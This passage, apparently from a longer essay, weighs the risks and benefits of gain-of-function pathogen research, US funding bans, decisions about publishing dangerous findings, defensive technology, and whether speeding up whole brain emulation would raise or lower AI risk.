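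Suppose natural flu pandemics kill 20 million people once every 50 years, and a discovery stays useful for 20 years. Over those 20 years, natural pandemics would kill eight million people on average. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, a year's work breaks even if it prevents one in 4,000 of those deaths, which a good discovery might do. On their highest figure, it would have to prevent more than one in six, and it is very hard to believe that one laboratory could do that with one year's work.

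This calculation doesn't include acceleration. Bringing dangerous AI forward by 21 minutes does harm only because people have 21 fewer minutes to prepare, whereas an escaped virus does harm even if people have had plenty of time. Replacement also works differently, because when two laboratories race to make the same discovery, each speeds it up only a little but adds its full risk of an accident. A virologist who joins a crowded field may therefore add almost nothing to knowledge and still add as much danger as the first one did.

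### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that it expected to make flu or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS deadlier or more contagious in mammals. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with an extra review of proposals involving potential pandemic pathogens. A broader policy followed in 2024. Until then, officials had mostly tried to weigh each dangerous project's benefits against its risks.

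In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. 虎嗅网 reported that they suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The July 2026 policy then ended federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, including those that make a pathogen more harmful, help it spread or bring back an extinct one. An independent board must first examine any project that might fall into one of these categories. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

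The ban covers an experiment only if it could have serious consequences for society, and a footnote says to weigh those consequences against the possible benefit to medicine. Deciding what the policy bans therefore still involves the old argument over whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

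It also leaves out most privately funded work. Institutions that take federal money must report dangerous research paid for by others, but stopping that research altogether would require a new law. After Congress stopped federal funding in 1996 for research that destroys human embryos, Sandberg writes, private donors and individual states paid for stem cell work, and the field carried on. The same may not happen with pathogen research, which offers investors less profit, but a concerned virologist shouldn't assume that no one will run an experiment the government won't fund.

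### Whether to publish a biological danger

The scientists who warned about mirror life had to decide whether to describe a catastrophe that few people had thought of. They chose to publish their warning, along with a long technical report. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues that the world can avoid this threat only if everybody knows about it.

That was probably right, because the people most likely to make mirror bacteria were well-meaning scientists with public grants. If the signatories had quietly changed subject, others could have kept applying for the same money without knowing why the experts had left. A malicious reader would learn of a goal that was still at least a decade away and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to reach. As the cost falls, general warnings will be easier to justify on these grounds than technical details.

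It is easier to decide against an experiment than to control what happens to its results. With an enhanced pathogen, the results themselves may be dangerous, because a description of what made a virus more contagious could help someone repeat the work. In late 2011 a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of Fouchier's ferret study and a similar one. A few months later the board supported publication of revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012. By then the strains existed, many people knew roughly what the teams had found, and secrecy would have kept the results from the health agencies they were supposed to help.

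Under the 2026 policy, some of that decision comes earlier. Before a board reviews a risky project, researchers must plan how to protect the information, which can include telling publishers before they submit a paper. The policy also encourages journals to review such papers more strictly. But it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even designing new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution on a government list. A biologist who works only at a computer can't cause a laboratory accident, but could still publish something that others misuse, and will often have to judge that risk without a board.

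### Developing defences first

A biologist can often reduce these risks without working with dangerous pathogens. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues set out the general strategy in a 2022 paper on differential technology development, which adapts Bostrom's proposal for use by governments, funders and companies. They noticed that efforts to make innovation responsible usually consider one technology at a time, although some technologies reduce the dangers of others. For instance, low-emission energy makes it easier to do without fossil fuels.

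They divide the relevant technologies into four kinds:

| Kind | What it does | A biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm, or could cause a catastrophe | A more contagious flu |
| Safety | Changes the risky technology to make it less harmful | A weakened strain for laboratory use |
| Defensive | Protects people without changing the risky technology | Vaccines and better masks |
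| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Making mirror drugs chemically, without mirror bacteria |

Like Bostrom, they would delay the kind that increases risk and bring forward the rest. Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors, uses vaccines as a historical example. Nothing obvious prevented people from inventing them before long sea voyages began, and if they had, the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that European ships brought.

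Sandbrink and colleagues accept that the strategy works only where people can foresee a technology's effects and change when it arrives, which they think is sometimes possible. Gain-of-function research can be hard to classify because the same experiment both helps people design vaccines, which its defenders would call defensive, and makes new pathogens, which its critics would call risk-increasing. A useful test is whether the protection would still work if nobody ever made the pathogen. Masks, clean indoor air and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses all pass this test, so a concerned biologist can work on them without settling the argument about accidents.

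Adamala and colleagues think countermeasures could protect only a fraction of what mirror bacteria might destroy, so having the defences first wouldn't make the bacteria safe to build. Defensive research on such a threat is a backup in case prevention fails.

### How AI differs

| | Mirror life | Enhanced pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Specialised laboratories, often with public money | Several rich companies and thousands of researchers |
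| Commercial reward | Small so far | Small | Enormous |
| Can protective work avoid the danger? | Mostly | Often, but not when it requires making the pathogen | Partly |

The mirror life scientists gave up a research goal when they changed their minds, whereas an AI company that stopped would have to explain itself to investors, customers and staff. AI meets one of Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban, since training the largest models requires huge, visible data centres. But demand for AI is about as strong as demand for any technology gets, and a finished model is software, which is easy to copy. The US government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s largely failed for that reason.

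Biologists also have a clearer place to stop than AI researchers do. Unlike mirror molecules, mirror cells could reproduce, so Adamala and colleagues could draw a line well short of the cell and still permit nearly all the useful research. AI has no equivalent line, since the same system can find a drug or attack a server, and nobody knows which small improvement will be the dangerous one. That makes it much harder to establish a norm about where to stop.

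In one respect, though, an AI safety researcher is better placed than a virologist who studies enhanced pathogens. The virologist may have to create a more dangerous strain to study it, whereas someone who tests a company's new model for dangerous behaviour is usually examining a system the company would have built anyway.

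## The same test in whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run it as software. If it worked, the software would remember what the person remembered and react as the person would. Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain, but concerned people have argued about it for years because some of them want to speed it up. They think copied human minds would be a safer route to powerful machines than AI designed from scratch. A neuroscientist offered a job in this field therefore has to work out whether speeding up emulation is harmful or helpful before estimating the size of the effect.

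### What an emulation needs

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, connected by 170 trillion synapses. To emulate one, scientists need a map of the connections and the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares ordinary AI to an aeroplane, which flies without copying a bird's feathers. An emulation does copy the brain's biology, including some cells that aren't neurons and the chemical systems that adjust how the whole brain behaves.

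Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* nearly four decades ago, but nobody has yet emulated the worm faithfully. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a review of ten years of attempts, reports that David Dalrymple, who was working on an emulation, put the chance of a complete simulation of the worm's nervous system at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by 2020. He left the project in 2012, and both dates passed without a working simulation.

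The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* describes the state of the field. The most advanced simulation of a whole animal, BAAIWorm, reproduces the basic movements of the same worm. Its connections have fixed strengths, so it can't learn, and it doesn't copy any individual worm. Researchers completed a wiring map of the adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, and early simulations of some of its circuits look promising. No such map exists for a mouse brain. Fewer than 500 people in the world work specifically on emulation.

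Scanning a human brain would mean slicing it up, which destroys it. With electron microscopes, this would now cost about $100 billion. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until ordinary microscopes can see the synapses, and might cut the cost to about $4 billion. Working out the rules by which synapses change during learning may be harder than scanning. These methods can image a synapse only once, so scientists can't use them to watch the same synapses change over several days in a living brain. Without the right rules, an emulation might behave plausibly for a few minutes but couldn't form new memories.

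### Why people hoped emulations would be safer

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom examined three reasons for preferring emulations to designed AI, and doubted all of them. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the passage, lists them with his replies:

- People already understand how human minds behave. But they know much less about how a *modified* emulation would behave, and engineers could design an AI to be easy to understand.
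- Emulations would start with human values. But a copy might be good enough to do useful work before it was good enough to preserve someone's character, and humans often aren't very nice.
- The change might be slower, because emulations might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. But it isn't clear that it would be slower, and a slow change makes it more likely that several rival powers emerge.

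He also worried about a coupling between technologies, meaning that work on one tends to produce another. People trying to build an emulation may first get *neuromorphic* AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person.

Neuromorphic AI could easily come before whole brain emulation, because an emulation project has to get every important detail of one brain right, whereas an AI company needs only a method that works. Long before anyone scanned a whole human brain, researchers would have years of data from mice and small pieces of human tissue that AI developers could use. The resulting system might learn as well as a brain does, but nobody would have given it a person's motives. Its builders also might not understand it well, because they would have copied parts of it from the brain without knowing why those parts work.

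The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) noted the overlap between AI and neuroscience and favoured less government funding for both AI and cognitive science.

The record so far suggests the coupling is weak. By the memo's count, neuroscience directly inspired only two major ideas in deep learning: the neural network itself and the convolutional network, a design used mainly for images. It contributed nothing significant to transformers or RLHF. The memo estimates that neuroscience now accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million spent on emulation would be about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two implies that the $100 million would bring AI forward by 0.2% of a year, or about 0.8 days.

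Neuroscience's past influence on AI may be a poor guide to its future influence if AI companies run out of ideas and the brain holds the one they need. The memo allows for this by supposing a 20% chance per decade of a neuroscience discovery worth five years of AI progress. Neuroscience would then contribute 10% of AI progress on average, and the same $100 million would bring AI forward by about two and a half days. Both figures come from an appendix that the memo describes as mostly written by Claude, so they are best treated as rough guesses.

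### Two transitions instead of one

Even if emulations arrived first and behaved well, somebody would probably go on to build AI that surpassed them. Humanity would then have to survive two dangerous transitions. If the first has a chance *a* of ending in catastrophe and the second a chance *b*, the total risk is

**1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)**

Suppose going straight to designed AI carries a 20% risk, and the arrival of emulations carries only 8%.

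| Path | First transition | Second transition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed AI only | 20% | None | 20% |
| Emulations first, and they don't help with AI | 8% | 20% | 26.4% |
| Emulations first, and they help a little | 8% | 15% | 21.8% |
| Emulations first, and they help a lot | 8% | 10% | 17.2% |

In the third row, each transition is safer than going straight to AI, but the total risk is still higher. Emulations have to reduce AI risk to about 13% before the longer path is worth taking.

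Bostrom gave several reasons to think they might. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them than over ordinary humans. They might also be smarter than the people who would otherwise be in charge. And the group that built them first could gain enough of a lead to develop AI carefully. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk is unclear.

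Coupling makes the last row less attractive too. An attempt at emulation could produce neuromorphic AI instead, which carries a 30% risk. If the chance of this is above about 22%, the attempt is worse than going straight to designed AI, even though successful emulation would have helped a lot.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who is pessimistic about controlling AI, expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, and is less worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or a world of many rival powers.

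### Which part should be ready last

In 2009, IBM announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's brain. It took 500 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity. The US military's research agency, DARPA, was spending at least $40 million on a chip that would imitate a mammal's brain. Robin Hanson expected brain emulations to transform the world within a century or so, but in *Bad Emulation Advance* he called these projects bad news.

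He argued that emulation needs computing power, brain scanning and models of cells, and that the one that matures last decides how abrupt the change will be:

- **Computing power last.** The first emulations are very expensive, and they take over jobs slowly as chips get cheaper. Many companies make chips, so no single group is likely to get far ahead.
- **Scanning last.** Progress is still fairly gradual, but the industry is small enough for a surprise investment to speed it up. The first team to scan someone successfully might gain great power, and copies of that one person could fill most of the available jobs before anyone scanned a second.
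- **Cell models last.** A sudden insight could make emulation possible overnight, when the scans and computers are already waiting. Whoever had the insight might gain a large economic or military advantage, and many workers could lose their jobs at once.

Hanson therefore wanted computing power to come last, and said DARPA was "funding exactly the wrong research". Bostrom also thought faster hardware was probably bad, partly because it would bring AI sooner and let people build it by brute force with less understanding. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that he too thought the order mattered, because it affects how much warning people get.

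On cell models, however, Hanson's advice conflicts with the worry about coupling. Someone building neuromorphic AI would want a better model of how neurons learn. A concerned person who follows Hanson should speed up work on such models, while one who fears neuromorphic AI should hold it back and perhaps improve scanning instead. Improving scanning at least avoids giving AI developers a learning rule, though they might still get ideas from detailed scans.

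Computing power has since grown rapidly. The memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million by the end of 2026. That would be enough for 2,000 emulations if they used all of it. Scanning or cell modelling will therefore probably be the last technology to be ready, as Hanson feared.

But the change might be gradual. Running one emulation would cost around $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, an hour's worth of human work would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a skilled professional. Even if a sudden insight made emulations possible tomorrow, companies would have little reason to replace their staff with them until the cost fell a lot.

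### Whether to help simulate a worm

In May 2014, Hanson's argument led someone who wanted to promote cell modelling to pledge $250 to OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate *C. elegans* cell by cell, which was raising money online. The donor asked in *OpenWorm and differential technological development* whether to give more, but soon remembered an earlier discussion that made the case look weaker.

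The project's coordinator, Stephen Larson, replied that better cell models would also help doctors diagnose disease and repair tissue. He expected somebody to do the work eventually, and thought it better for volunteers to publish it than for a private company to own it. This is a good argument against a monopoly, but publishing the work doesn't protect against neuromorphic AI, since careless developers can read public code too.

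The donor thought the medical benefits were small compared with the possible transformation of society, and explained the fear of neuromorphic AI. A sceptic answered that cell simulation would lead to gradual change rather than a sudden superintelligence. The sceptic added the overhang argument, that developing it early would make a jump even less likely because the simulations would have to run on weaker computers. The donor wasn't fully reassured, and asked how long the world would last if everybody owned a pistol that fired nuclear weapons, since people can lose control of a dangerous technology even if it spreads slowly.

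Another participant pointed out that OpenWorm was tiny beside the US government's $3 billion BRAIN Initiative. This participant suggested giving elsewhere, since it was hard to tell whether emulation was good or bad and many other causes had benefits that clearly outweighed their risks. That was sensible advice. At the memo's rate of 0.8 days per $100 million, a $250 pledge would bring AI forward by about a sixth of a second, so it would do little harm but also give the donor little influence. A year later, Larson told CNN that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30% of the way to its goal, according to *Whole Brain Emulation*.

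### Has AI left emulation behind?

The 2026 memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. A human emulation is very unlikely by then at present levels of funding. Even if AGI arrived tomorrow and did all the thinking, the remaining work would be largely serial. Researchers would have to grow neurons and test them to learn the rules, check the method on a whole mouse brain, and only then scan a person. The memo estimates that this would take six months if nearly everything went right, and more realistically over a year.

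AI would keep improving in the meantime. Emulations could still help if governments stopped AI development for long enough, so the memo estimates what $100 million spent now would add in that case. It guesses that the money would make emulations available 0.3 months sooner. This matters only if the halt survives until the earlier date but collapses before the later one. If emulations take *T* months to build, the money saves Δ months, and the halt has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, the probability of this is approximately

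***h*Δ × e^(−*hT*)**

It is highest when the halt lasts *T* months on average. With *T* at 12 and Δ at 0.3, that gives 0.9%, which the author lowers to 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The author assumes a 1% chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful during it. The author also assumes that having them in time would lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three figures gives a 3 in a million reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

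The memo calls the day or so of AI acceleration from the same money "essentially negligible", but the benefit of the emulation work is also tiny. If each lost day adds 3 to 128 in a million to the risk, losing 0.8 days adds about 2 to 100 in a million. Over most of that range, the acceleration does more harm than the emulation work does good. The author thinks neuroscience most likely contributes nothing to AI progress, in which case there is no harm, but a small chance of a large contribution raises the average.

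Supporters have known about the timing problem for some time. Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023) lists a talk by Dalrymple on rethinking uploading if AI is ten years away, and another on what AI can do for emulation. AI can already take over some of the slowest work. In one project, experts spent more than three and a half hours per neuron correcting the computer's tracing. At that rate, a human brain would take 300 billion hours. But emulations were supposed to come before AI that can do everything else as well, so faster tracing only partly answers the objection.

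Another answer is that the research can help before anyone completes an emulation. Steven Byrnes's *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) argues for speeding up the mapping of connections between neurons to improve the chances of a good transition to AGI. The memo is sceptical of emulation but accepts that neuroscience might reveal something useful about how brains form values, and that safety researchers could use this long before a complete emulation exists. The same research could also show AI developers how the brain learns so efficiently, so a neuroscientist who pursues it faces the same decisions about publication as any other safety researcher.

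The case for emulation itself now depends on a long agreed slowdown. The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposed would be too short to build an emulation, while a ten-year delay like the one in *AI 2040* would leave plenty of time. Someone who thinks a long halt is ten times as likely as the memo assumes should raise the estimated benefit of spending $100 million to 30 in a million, which is within the estimated range of the harm.

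The neuroscientist can apply these figures to one career. If five years of work is worth $500,000 to the field, it brings AI forward by about six minutes, less than a third of the graduate's 21 minutes. If each lost day adds 27 in a million to the risk, those six minutes add 0.1 in a million, while the memo's assumptions imply a benefit of only 0.015 in a million. To justify the job as a way of reducing risk, the neuroscientist would need to expect a much longer halt than the one assumed in the memo, or a finding about human values that AI safety researchers could use within a few years.
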